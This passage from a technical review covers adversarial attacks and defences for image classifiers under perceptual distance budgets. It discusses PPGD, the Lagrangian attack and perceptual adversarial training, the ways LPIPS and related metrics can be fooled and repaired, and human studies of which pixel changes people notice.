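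PGD's gradient step and projection are both easy for the common Lp norms and hard for LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate these steps in their first attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD).

For a small change δ, the activations change by roughly Jδ, where J is a table of how much each activation responds to each pixel value. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of size η is the δ that solves

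maximise g · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

The solution points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. If the activations were the pixels themselves, this would be the ordinary L2 step along the gradient. Multiplying by the inverse gives more weight to changes that barely affect the activations, so the pixels can change more for the same LPIPS distance.

For a 224×224 photograph, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so the program never computes the full matrix. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of JᵀJ with a vector. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the attack stops after five rounds.

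If the new image lies outside the budget, the attack must find a nearby image inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate methods. One moves back along the straight line to the original, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. The other, based on Newton's method, uses the slope of the LPIPS distance to estimate the shortest way back, and usually takes two or three steps. Against one robust classifier, PPGD reduced accuracy to 45.2% with the straight-line method and to 28.7% with Newton's.

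### The Lagrangian attack

The other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, lets the image leave the ball during the search but charges it for doing so. It maximises

M(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where M is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to the excess outside it.

The attack works as follows:

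1. Add a little random noise to the image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Take a series of gradient steps on the formula. Before each step, make a tiny trial move to measure how quickly LPIPS distance grows in that direction, and scale the step to the intended LPIPS size. The steps shrink from ε to ε/10.
3. If the result is outside the budget, multiply λ by 10. Repeat the search, for five rounds in all.
4. If the final image is still outside, project it back.

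A related method drops the budget. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced the L2 penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack with LPIPS, so that every change is penalized, however small. They also tried SSIM and a rescaled form of mean squared error. All three versions fooled the classifier every time, but the error-based version left visible grain and the SSIM version left noise along the edges of the picture. The LPIPS version made much larger changes than the ordinary attack, and some of them resembled a change in lighting. The evidence that its changes are hard to see consists of example images.

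### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the formula of Mądry and colleagues, but the attack searches all images x′ whose learned perceptual distance from x satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε, instead of an Lp ball around x.

The full Lagrangian attack is too slow to run on every training image, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that makes a single search, raises λ steadily from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. With ten steps and a self-bounded distance, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for PGD.

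Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and five days on four cards for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The training program attacks only the images that the classifier already gets right. On CIFAR-10, this restriction raised accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 82.4% but made the classifier somewhat less robust.

In self-bounded training, the distance changes as the classifier learns. In principle, the classifier could make its task easier by becoming more sensitive to changes in the image, because larger activation differences leave fewer images within the budget. Measuring distance with a fixed external network prevents this.

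### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers against five attacks that PAT does not use in training: L∞ changes of 4/255, L2 changes of 4.7, changes to JPEG data, stAdv's pixel movements and ReColorAdv's colour maps. Union accuracy covers all five, and the last column gives accuracy under the Lagrangian attack at a budget of 0.5.

| Training, ImageNet-100 | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Lagrangian |
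|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

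On this dataset, PAT with AlexNet gives almost the same results as L2 training on unaltered images and on the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. Its union accuracy is twice as high because it better resists stAdv, which moves parts of the image, and ReColorAdv, which changes its colours. Pixel distance measures these two kinds of change worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring how far each attack moves an image. The Lp distances differ greatly between attacks, so an Lp ball that covered them all would have to be huge. The LPIPS distances are similar, so one moderate budget can cover them all.

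The Lagrangian attack still reduced the accuracy of the most robust of these classifiers to 2.4%. PAT gives useful protection against attacks that were not used in training, but almost none against the strongest attack within its own threat model.

The CIFAR-10 tests used L∞ changes of 8/255, L2 changes of 1, stAdv and ReColorAdv. They also included a model trained on all four attacks with Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy.

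| Training, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

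Self-bounded PAT matched the model trained on all four attacks in a quarter of the training time. But it was much less robust to L∞ attacks than a model trained on them, and the AlexNet version was 23 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary model, which scored 94.8%. Manifold regularisation, which uses random changes instead of attacks, reached 21.2% union accuracy and 72.1% accuracy on unaltered images.

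PAT also helped against accidental corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather. On ImageNet-100, these raised the self-bounded model's error rate 37% as much as they raised AlexNet's, compared with 41% for the L2-trained model.

### How much depends on the size of the ball?

Because the fast training attack skips the projection, some of its images lie outside the budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.4 without a projection had a similar effect, reducing union accuracy to 4.9%. Nearly all of the loss came from stAdv, where accuracy dropped from 46.4% to 17.9% with the projection and 10.3% with the lower budget. So the gain on unseen attacks depends heavily on training against a set of images larger than the stated ball.

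Size, rather than LPIPS itself, also explains why PAT resisted stAdv and ReColorAdv better than models trained specifically on those attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the budgets used to train those models, they did better than PAT, with 76.1% accuracy under stAdv and 81.2% under ReColorAdv.

They also argue that the LPIPS ball nearly contains the Lp and spatial threat models. As evidence, they show that almost every photograph vulnerable to L2 attacks or stAdv is also vulnerable to the Lagrangian attack. However, this compares which photographs each attack succeeds on, and doesn't show that the altered images lie inside the ball. An attack that succeeds on nearly every photograph would show the same overlap with any other attack. On CIFAR-10, the images from the four test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, above the training budget of 1 and more than twice the testing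 budget of 0.5.

The threat model is meant to cover images that people cannot distinguish from the original, so it excludes many visibly changed images that keep the same label, including those produced by some attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of adversarial patches, which cover part of a picture with a conspicuous sticker. People see the sticker but still name the object correctly. A car repainted from red to blue and a dog turned by 30° are similar cases.

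Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as classification. This applies to LPIPS as well, so a small LPIPS distance does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

### A stronger attack on the same defence

In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Liang, Liang and colleagues attacked a released PAT model with PyGRANSO, a general program for constrained optimisation. PyGRANSO needs no projection and accepts almost any distance that has a gradient. PGD normally stops after a fixed number of steps, whereas PyGRANSO checks whether the image meets the constraints and whether further steps are likely to help.

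The main difficulty is that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, which adds two constraints for each of the photograph's 150,528 values. Liang and colleagues combine these into a single constraint by listing how far each value falls outside the range and requiring the L2 length of that list to be zero. They also cap the reward for fooling the classifier, so that the search doesn't keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer while violating the constraints.

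The table gives results on the ImageNet-100 validation set with a budget of 0.5. An attack succeeds only if the final image is within the budget.

| Attack | Success rate | Images outside the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast Lagrangian attack | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Full Lagrangian attack | 97.0% | 0% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 100% | 0% |

The model therefore has no robustness at this budget. The second row also supports the concern about the training attack, which often leaves the ball. With the usual training loss, 73.8% of the attack's images were outside the ball.

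Liang and colleagues then looked for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the model makes a mistake. That distance was far below 0.5 for each of 85 photographs, and they conclude that a budget of 0.5 is too large to be reasonable. This follows if a budget is meant to separate strong models from weak ones, but not if it is meant to mark the limit of what people notice, because the model's mistakes at smaller distances don't show whether 0.5 is above that limit.

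PAT's robustness to Lp attacks held up much better than its robustness to LPIPS attacks. Using several attacks together, including their own, Liang and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy to 40.5% for L2 changes of 4.7 and 45.1% for L∞ changes of about 4/255. These are slightly below the 41.0% and 46.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported for this kind of model.

### How PAT fared against 180 attacks

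In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each defence on each of the 180 attacks by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack alone, then multiplying by 100. They ranked the defences by their average score and by their worst score.

PAT came second on the worst-case ranking, with a score of 3.04. The winner, with 3.30, was a version of PAT that also penalises the classifier for giving different outputs to two altered versions of the same image. For every defence, at least one attack left the classifier doing worse than random guessing.

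The three defences with the highest average scores had all trained on Lp attacks, and the best scored 67.8. The top two had also used extra training images, which seem to matter as much as the choice of distance. When Dai and colleagues trained a PAT model with a million synthetic images, its average score rose to 69.1, although they used somewhat weaker attacks for that test. Its worst-case score hardly changed.

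Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. PAT had the best score of any defence against stAdv, about 50, but remained weak against elastic warping. As PAT training went on, the models improved in the worst case against every kind of attack except elastic warping, where they got worse. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because larger networks fit the training attack too closely.

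A very low worst-case score may partly reflect the range of attack strengths tested. The L∞ attacks went up to 0.1, a distance at which Sharif and colleagues could mislead most people. At such strengths, some of the classifier's errors may not be errors by human standards. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy corrects for attacks that are hard for every model, but it doesn't show whether the original label still fits the image.

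### Successors and newer metrics

Purification defences try to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares several of them with adversarial training, including PAT. It reports that adversarially trained models mainly resist the attacks used in their training, while purification generalises well to unseen ones. This finding is less favourable to PAT than the earlier results. Purification is also harder to test, because many of its methods involve randomness or a search. Dai and colleagues left such defences off their leaderboard because they feared that standard attacks would not measure their robustness accurately.

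LPIPS is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) showed that small changes to an image can fool it. An attacker who searches the LPIPS ball might therefore find an image that the metric wrongly scores as close to the original. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains the metric adversarially on the human choices that Zhang and colleagues collected. The resulting metric matches human choices about as often as LPIPS does on unaltered images, and much more often under attack. It can replace LPIPS directly in both PPGD and the Lagrangian attack.

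DreamSim, a newer metric, combines three large pretrained networks and adjusts them to match NIGHTS, a set of human choices. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), it agrees with those choices better than any other metric, but attacks can fool it too. *LipSim* (2023) trains a replacement to imitate DreamSim, using a network whose output can never change by more than the L2 length of the change to its input. This bound makes it possible to prove limits on how far a small pixel change can shift the measured distance. The 2025 paper instead builds metrics from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and reports the best robustness of any such metric so far.

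These projects make the metric harder to fool, but they don't train a classifier on every image within a DreamSim distance. Such a classifier might also be robust to different changes than one trained with LPIPS, because DreamSim captures more of what a picture shows and so could assign a small distance to two images that people can easily tell apart. The changes allowed by a DreamSim budget would probably be closer to those that preserve an image's label than to those people can't see.

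## Can the perceptual metric itself be fooled?

LPIPS compares images by their activations in a neural network, so it has adversarial examples too. This makes the perceptual threat model partly circular. Researchers turned to LPIPS because image classifiers react to changes that people can't see, but then relied on another image classifier's activations to measure whether a change is visible.

*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) says that a perceptual distance should be large when people see a large difference between two images and small when they find them similar. A metric can therefore fail by giving a *false alarm*, where it scores images that look the same as far apart, or a *miss*, where it scores images that look clearly different as close.

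Errors in the perceptual metric affect attacks and defences in the same way as a badly fitting Lp ball. False alarms place unchanged-looking images outside the budget, so neither the attack nor the training covers them. Misses allow visibly altered images within the budget.

Kettunen and colleagues produced both misses and false alarms. To find misses, they measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph as far towards an unrelated picture as that distance allowed. Across 30 photographs, the resulting images averaged about 16 times the noisy copy's L2 distance from the original, and the published examples look nothing like the original. To find false alarms, they searched within a small L2 distance of a photograph for the image with the largest LPIPS distance from it. With the VGG network, this LPIPS distance averaged three times that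 between different photographs in the collection. They judged the images by eye and did not test them on viewers.

### Uneven sensitivity

Both failures arise because LPIPS is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. For a small change v, the distance is roughly ½vᵀHv, where the matrix H describes the metric's sensitivity in every direction. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that the greatest sensitivity is about 112 million times the least. Since LPIPS is a squared distance, an attacker can move the image about 10,000 times as far in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one for the same score. The estimate comes from 64×64 images and holds only very close to the original image.

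Perceptual projected gradient descent, the LPIPS attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, is designed to favour image changes that barely increase the LPIPS distance. It is meant to exploit the changes that people can't see, but others are visible, so an attack on a classifier can also exploit the metric's errors without being designed to.

A good perceptual metric has to be more sensitive to some changes than to others, in the same way that human vision is. Making it equally sensitive in every direction would not solve the problem, because for small changes it would then be squared L2 distance multiplied by a constant.

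### Reversing a comparison

Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily an attack can reverse a metric's ranking of two distorted copies of a reference image. They took the 12,227 cases from BAPPS, the dataset of human judgments behind LPIPS, in which all five viewers had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. They then altered that copy until the metric ranked the other one closer.

PGD could change each value by about 4 steps out of 255, and the fast gradient sign method by about 6. A third attack changed a single pixel. The table gives the share of reversals among cases where the metric originally agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are two other learned metrics.

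| Metric | PGD | Fast gradient sign | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 100% | 87% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 27% | 67% |

Nobody asked viewers to choose again after the attack. The claim that people would keep their choice rests on the original unanimous votes and the researchers' inspection of the images. The claim is plausible for PGD, because its successful attacks on AlexNet LPIPS changed the images by a root-mean-square of only 1.3 steps, and Redgrave and Czajka found that people almost always miss changes of 1 step. A single altered pixel in a 64×64 patch may be easier to spot.

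Not every reversal is a sign of a serious fault in the metric. A change can't alter an L2 distance by more than its own L2 length, so when L2 reverses under a small change, the two copies must have been nearly tied. Some of the LPIPS reversals are probably near-ties too. But AlexNet LPIPS reversed three times as often as L2 under PGD, even though it had agreed with people in 92% of cases before the attack, compared with 80% for L2.

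Ghildyal and Liu also altered the copy that every viewer had judged less similar to the original. After a PGD attack, AlexNet LPIPS ranked that copy as the closer one in 60% of cases, which is a mild miss.

Attacks designed for one metric can fool others. Ghildyal and Liu combined stAdv's pixel movements with 20 PGD steps to attack AlexNet LPIPS, then scored the same images with other metrics. The attack reversed VGG LPIPS's result in 43% of cases, DISTS's in 33%, SSIM's in 26% and L2's in 12%. A similar test on a second collection used PGD alone and 256×256 images, and few metrics' results reversed more than 7% of the time.

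*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures as a safeguard, because any single one can disagree with the others or be open to attack. Using several makes it less likely that one metric's weakness will decide the result, but the nine are not independent checks if they share some weaknesses. Fazlija and colleagues found that none of 15 metrics reliably tracked human ratings across six unrestricted attacks.

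### Small L∞ changes with large LPIPS distances

*R-LPIPS* tests for false alarms with an attack that moves a photograph's activations as far as possible within an L∞ budget of 0.05. Nearly every photograph in the ImageNet-100 validation set ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5, the usual testing budget for perceptual adversarial training (PAT). PAT's threat model would therefore exclude almost all of the attacked images.

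The paper calls a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, but that is about 13 steps out of 255, and people in Redgrave and Czajka's study usually noticed changes of 8 steps. The experiment shows that LPIPS is very sensitive to such changes, but some of the large distances may reflect differences that people would see.

A second experiment attacked PAT classifiers on CIFAR-10, using the paper's own metric, R-LPIPS, to limit the change. PPGD reduced the accuracy of the AlexNet version of PAT to 26.6% with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and to 4.3% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. But R-LPIPS gives smaller distances than LPIPS for the same attacked images, so the same limit probably allows larger changes. A fair comparison would need limits that allow changes viewers find equally noticeable.

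### Averaging over random transformations

To make LPIPS harder to fool, Kettunen and colleagues propose E-LPIPS, which shifts, flips, recolours, dims and shrinks both images in the same random way before computing LPIPS. It then averages the distance over many such transformations, because a change tuned to one version of the picture tends to lose its effect in others. E-LPIPS also switches off a random 1% of activations and compares more layers than LPIPS does, including the input colours, so the score includes a pixel-by-pixel L2 comparison.

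The search for misses now ended only 3 times as far from the original as the noisy copy was, compared with 16 times for LPIPS. In the search for false alarms, the largest distance fell from about 3 times the average distance between different photographs to 0.63 times that average. Both attacks took the random transformations into account.

Similar averaging does not protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that an attacker can fool a classifier by changing only its output, but must control activations throughout the network to fool the metric. They offer no guarantee, however, and Ghildyal and Liu's combined attack still reversed the E-LPIPS result in 33% of cases. A single E-LPIPS evaluation takes about 10% longer than an LPIPS evaluation, but a precise distance requires at least 300 evaluations.

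### Training the metric on attacked images

R-LPIPS uses adversarial training, which alters one of the two distorted copies within an Lp ball and trains the metric to still match the choice that people made. This changes only the weights on AlexNet's patterns, not AlexNet itself, so it can reduce the influence of patterns that attacks exploit but can't make those patterns more stable.

How much adversarial training helps depends on the attack. When PGD changed one copy by up to 8/255, agreement with people was 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS, averaged over six kinds of distortion. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) retested both metrics using AutoAttack with the same limit and found agreement of 13.5% for LPIPS and 29.8% for R-LPIPS. Adversarial training more than doubled the score but left it well below the 50% expected from guessing.

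Gushchin and colleagues also point out that training a metric differs from training a classifier. A small attack leaves a picture's correct label unchanged, but it may make the picture look slightly worse, which changes the correct quality score. Some earlier methods adjusted the target score using another metric, which an attacker might also be able to fool.

Their method, anchored adversarial training, avoids that adjustment. It leaves half of each training batch unaltered as anchors. For each attacked image, it finds the anchors that people rated just above and just below the original, and penalises the metric only if the attacked image's score falls outside the range between the two anchors' scores. This raised agreement under AutoAttack to 45.9% for LPIPS, and from 37.6% to 58.0% for their own metric, BiRQA. Training LPIPS this way took 339 minutes instead of 46.

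They also prove a limit on the error. On a ten-point scale, the error is at most 0.45 if the anchors' scores are within 0.1 of the human ratings, the nearest anchors are within 0.25 of each image, and no score leaves its range by more than 0.1. The limit covers only the attacked images in the batch, so a stronger attack could still cause a larger error.

### Limiting how fast the metric can change

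DreamSim is even easier to fool than LPIPS. According to *LipSim*, DreamSim's agreement with the human choices in NIGHTS falls from 96% to 46% when an attacker changes the reference image by an L2 distance of 0.5, and to below 1% at a distance of 2. Spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, these attacks would change each color value by about 0.3 and 1.3 on the 0–255 scale.

LipSim instead uses a single network f with a strict limit on its sensitivity:

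‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The output is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and the distance d between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their lists. Changing x by δ therefore alters its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂. When the metric has to choose which of two images, x₀ or x₁, is closer to x, no change to x with an L2 length below

|d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

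can reverse the choice. Computing this certificate takes no extra sampling. Earlier certificates for perceptual metrics relied on random smoothing, which needs many samples per image and gives loose bounds.

LipSim learns to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet and then trains on NIGHTS. It still agrees with people 72% of the time when images are altered by an L2 length of 2, but its guarantees cover only much smaller changes. Its choice is correct and provably stable in 63% of cases for changes up to a length of 36/255, and in only 11% for changes up to 108/255. Even the larger of these changes, spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, would shift each color value by less than a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. A stricter training setting raises the two guaranteed figures to 66% and 23%, but lowers agreement on unaltered images from 86% to 83%.

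Limiting a network's sensitivity prevents false alarms, but the network can still miss differences that people see. For example, a network that gave every image the same list of numbers would be perfectly stable but would score a cat and a car as identical. Training on human choices discourages this.

### Metrics built on robust CLIP models

A metric can become more robust without agreeing less with people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* adversarially trains CLIP's image network on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255. One method trains the network to keep its output for an attacked image close to CLIP's original output for the clean image. Another trains it to match attacked images with the correct class names. Neither method uses human judgements of similarity.

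Both methods raised the networks' agreement with people, typically by 3 to 7 percentage points. The paper suggests that adversarial training suppresses faint patterns that people don't use and gives more weight to shape. Once the networks also trained on NIGHTS, their advantage on it nearly disappeared. The robust networks also classified unaltered images less accurately.

Under L∞ changes of 4/255, the best of these metrics without training on human choices kept 82% agreement on NIGHTS, but at most 29% on BAPPS. R-LPIPS kept 7% on BAPPS. NIGHTS pictures differ in things like pose, colour and number of objects, while BAPPS patches differ in blur, noise and similar distortions, which a small attack can probably imitate more easily. BAPPS is the more relevant test for a threat model meant to contain only indistinguishable images.

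The same paper tests a practical use, detecting pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. An attacker changed each image by up to 8/255 to bring it closer to safe pictures. Detection fell from 96% to 5% with DreamSim, but only from 92% to 75% with a robust CLIP model.

### Tolerating small shifts

E-LPIPS moves both images together, so it doesn't address a shift of one image relative to the other. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) redesigns LPIPS for this case by adding filters before the steps that discard values and changing how the network pools and pads its inputs.

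A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but people sometimes notice it. In the study's first experiment, thirty people saw pairs of 256×256 crops side by side, knowing that one might be shifted. They called the pair the same 93% of the time with no shift, 81% with a one-pixel shift, 56% with two pixels and 35% with three.

Shifting both distorted copies by one pixel relative to the reference reversed LPIPS's ranking of which copy was closer to the reference in 2.6% of cases. The redesigned version of LPIPS reduced this to 0.7%. The ranking reversed in 3.6% of cases with L2 distance and in 5.8% with E-LPIPS, which averages over random transformations, so the averaging did not protect against this shift.

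*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) introduced PIM, a metric trained on neighbouring video frames instead of human choices. In a test of whether two patches look the same, a two-pixel shift lowered PIM's score by 1 point and LPIPS's by 3. The comparison assumes that the shift would not change people's answers, which is doubtful because people in the later study noticed 44% of two-pixel shifts.

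A metric that tolerates a uniform shift may still be fooled by a designed one. When Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv alone to attack AlexNet LPIPS, the resulting images also reversed the judgment of one version of PIM in 31% of cases, but that of VGG LPIPS in only 6%.

### Agreement with people before and after each repair

The table compares each repaired metric with the one it modifies or replaces. The scoring methods, attacks and networks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

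| Repair | Human choices | Unaltered images, before → after | Under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations (E-LPIPS) | BAPPS | 68.7% → 69.2% | Not reported |
| Adversarial training (R-LPIPS) | BAPPS | 69.8% → 69.2% | 59.9% → 62.4% |
| Anchored training of LPIPS | BAPPS | 74.2% → 73.6% | 13.5% → 45.9% |
| Limited sensitivity (LipSim, replacing DreamSim) | NIGHTS | 96.2% → 85.6% | 0.9% → 72.2% |
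| Robust CLIP | NIGHTS | 87.2% → 92.3% | 0% → 81.9% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | BAPPS | 70.5% → 70.4% | Not reported |

Only LipSim, the one repair here with a certificate, loses much agreement on unaltered images.

### Does Lp distance return one level down?

Researchers introduced perceptual metrics to replace Lp distance, but they still use it to judge whether those metrics work. All of these repairs except the shift-tolerant designs rely on it. R-LPIPS, BiRQA and the robust CLIP models train on changes within an Lp ball, LipSim's certificate is an L2 radius, and Kettunen and colleagues treat images a small L2 distance apart as looking the same.

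Very small Lp changes are a reasonable way to test a perceptual metric for false alarms, where it assigns a large distance to images that look the same. Two images that are nearly identical in every pixel should get a small distance, so the test needs only an Lp limit that is sufficient for a change to be imperceptible. A definition of imperceptible change would need a limit that is both necessary and sufficient, and no single Lp limit is. The metric can still give small distances to images outside the Lp ball, such as a slightly shifted copy, so the Lp limit does not become the new threat model.

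LipSim's certificates meet this standard, because they cover average changes of less than one step per value. Training budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are harder to justify, because people often notice changes of that size in photographs. A metric trained to ignore them may learn to ignore visible noise, similar to the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust classifiers. This matters less if the threat model only requires changes to preserve labels, because noise of this size rarely changes what people call the object in a photograph.

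Adversarial training may nevertheless reduce the metric's largest errors. The robust CLIP paper starts from a plain grey image and searches for an image whose CLIP output matches that of a given photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the search produces noise that the metric scores as close to the photograph, while with an adversarially trained version it produces a recognisable picture of the same subject. The evidence is a set of example images showing large differences, not the faint ones that matter for indistinguishability.

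An Lp ball doesn't help test for misses, because a large Lp distance doesn't prove that a low perceptual score is wrong. Two images can be far apart in Lp distance and still look alike, as the shifted stripes do. An algorithm can search for images that a metric scores as close, but people have to judge whether the images look different.

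## Which measure best predicts what people notice?

LPIPS has the best evidence as a predictor of what people notice for small changes to pixel values. No measure that researchers have compared with human ratings predicts those ratings well for the large changes of colour and content that unrestricted attacks make. Both findings come from experiments that compared the measures with people's judgements of attacked images.

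The results of the three main experiments seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks participants did. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM, a transport distance and a network's features all fitted people's judgements worse than an Lp distance with p = 3. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people noticed an attack. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with people's ratings and found none reliable.

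### Raising a change until it shows

Sen and colleagues measured just-noticeable differences. Each participant saw a photograph and used two arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a change to it, one step at a time. They submitted the picture as soon as they could see a difference. They could go back to the original for another look, and nobody told them what kind of change to expect.

The experiment used pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat from earlier attack papers, at 299×299 pixels. It tested ten directions of change. Two came from attacks on the network Inception V3, one with the fast gradient sign method and one with PGD. The other eight altered a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts. The set could be a single value, 288 values, a central box of 101×101 pixels or the whole picture. Values below 128 rose and the rest fell, so each could change by up to 128 steps without leaving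 the range from 0 to 255. Applied to the whole picture, this rule lowers the contrast by brightening the dark parts and darkening the bright ones.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the results of the 42 who passed an attention check. The check consisted of four extra trials in which the picture stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. To pass, participants had to stop within two steps of that point in all four trials.

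### A test that rules out every p at once

People don't judge changes by any of the common Lp distances. If they did, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from it. On the panda, the median participant noticed scattered coloured dots at an L1 distance of 8,928, but noticed the gradient sign pattern only at 1,068,581, about 120 times as far. On the macaw, the just-noticeable L2 distances were about 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the loss of contrast. On the cat, a small box became noticeable at an L∞ distance of 35 and a large box at 12. L0 fails because the number of changed values stays the same as a change gets stronger, yet people miss the change at one strength and notice it at a higher one.

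That leaves infinitely many other values of p. Sen and colleagues dealt with them all by using changes of a special form. If a change alters s values by a steps each, its Lp distance is

(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

Two changes to the same number of values, s, have equal Lp distances only if their strength, a, is also equal, whatever p is. So if any Lp distance correctly predicted what people notice, changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same strength.

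On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at fewer steps when the values were around the eyes than when they were scattered over the picture. The medians were 37 and 62 steps, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. On the panda, spreading the change across colours had a similar effect. The median was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values, but 31 for all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

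For every p above zero, the formula also predicts that people will notice a change at a lower strength if it covers more values. The panda picture showed the opposite. The median strength at which people noticed the change was 6 steps for the 101×101 box and 9.5 for the whole picture, which covers almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the box stood out against the black-and-white animal.

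The gradient sign attack pattern and the loss of contrast each change nearly every value by the same amount. But on the panda, the median participant noticed the attack pattern at about 4 steps per value and the loss of contrast at 9.5. The two changes differ mainly in which values go up and which go down, and Lp distance doesn't measure that.

### Why p = 3 came closest

For four of the changes to the panda, the table lists the median strength at which people noticed the change, converted into Lp distances. The strength in steps is also the L∞ distance for these changes. A perfect measure would give the same number in every row.

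| Change to the panda | Values changed | L∞ | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered dots, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central box | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | 9.6 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

L1 greatly overrates faint changes to the whole picture because it gives too much weight to the number of changed values. L∞ gives that number no weight, so it overrates strong changes to a few values. L3 lies between these extremes, but its distances still differ by a factor of more than three.

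Sen and colleagues compared the measures on all their data. They divided each distance by the original photograph's distance from a black image, then calculated the standard deviation over all participants and directions, which was lowest for the 3-norm. However, a measure that gives small numbers to every change will have a small standard deviation even if those numbers vary tenfold. The ratios in the table avoid this problem, and the 3-norm also does better on them than the three usual norms, but they cover only one photograph and four kinds of change.

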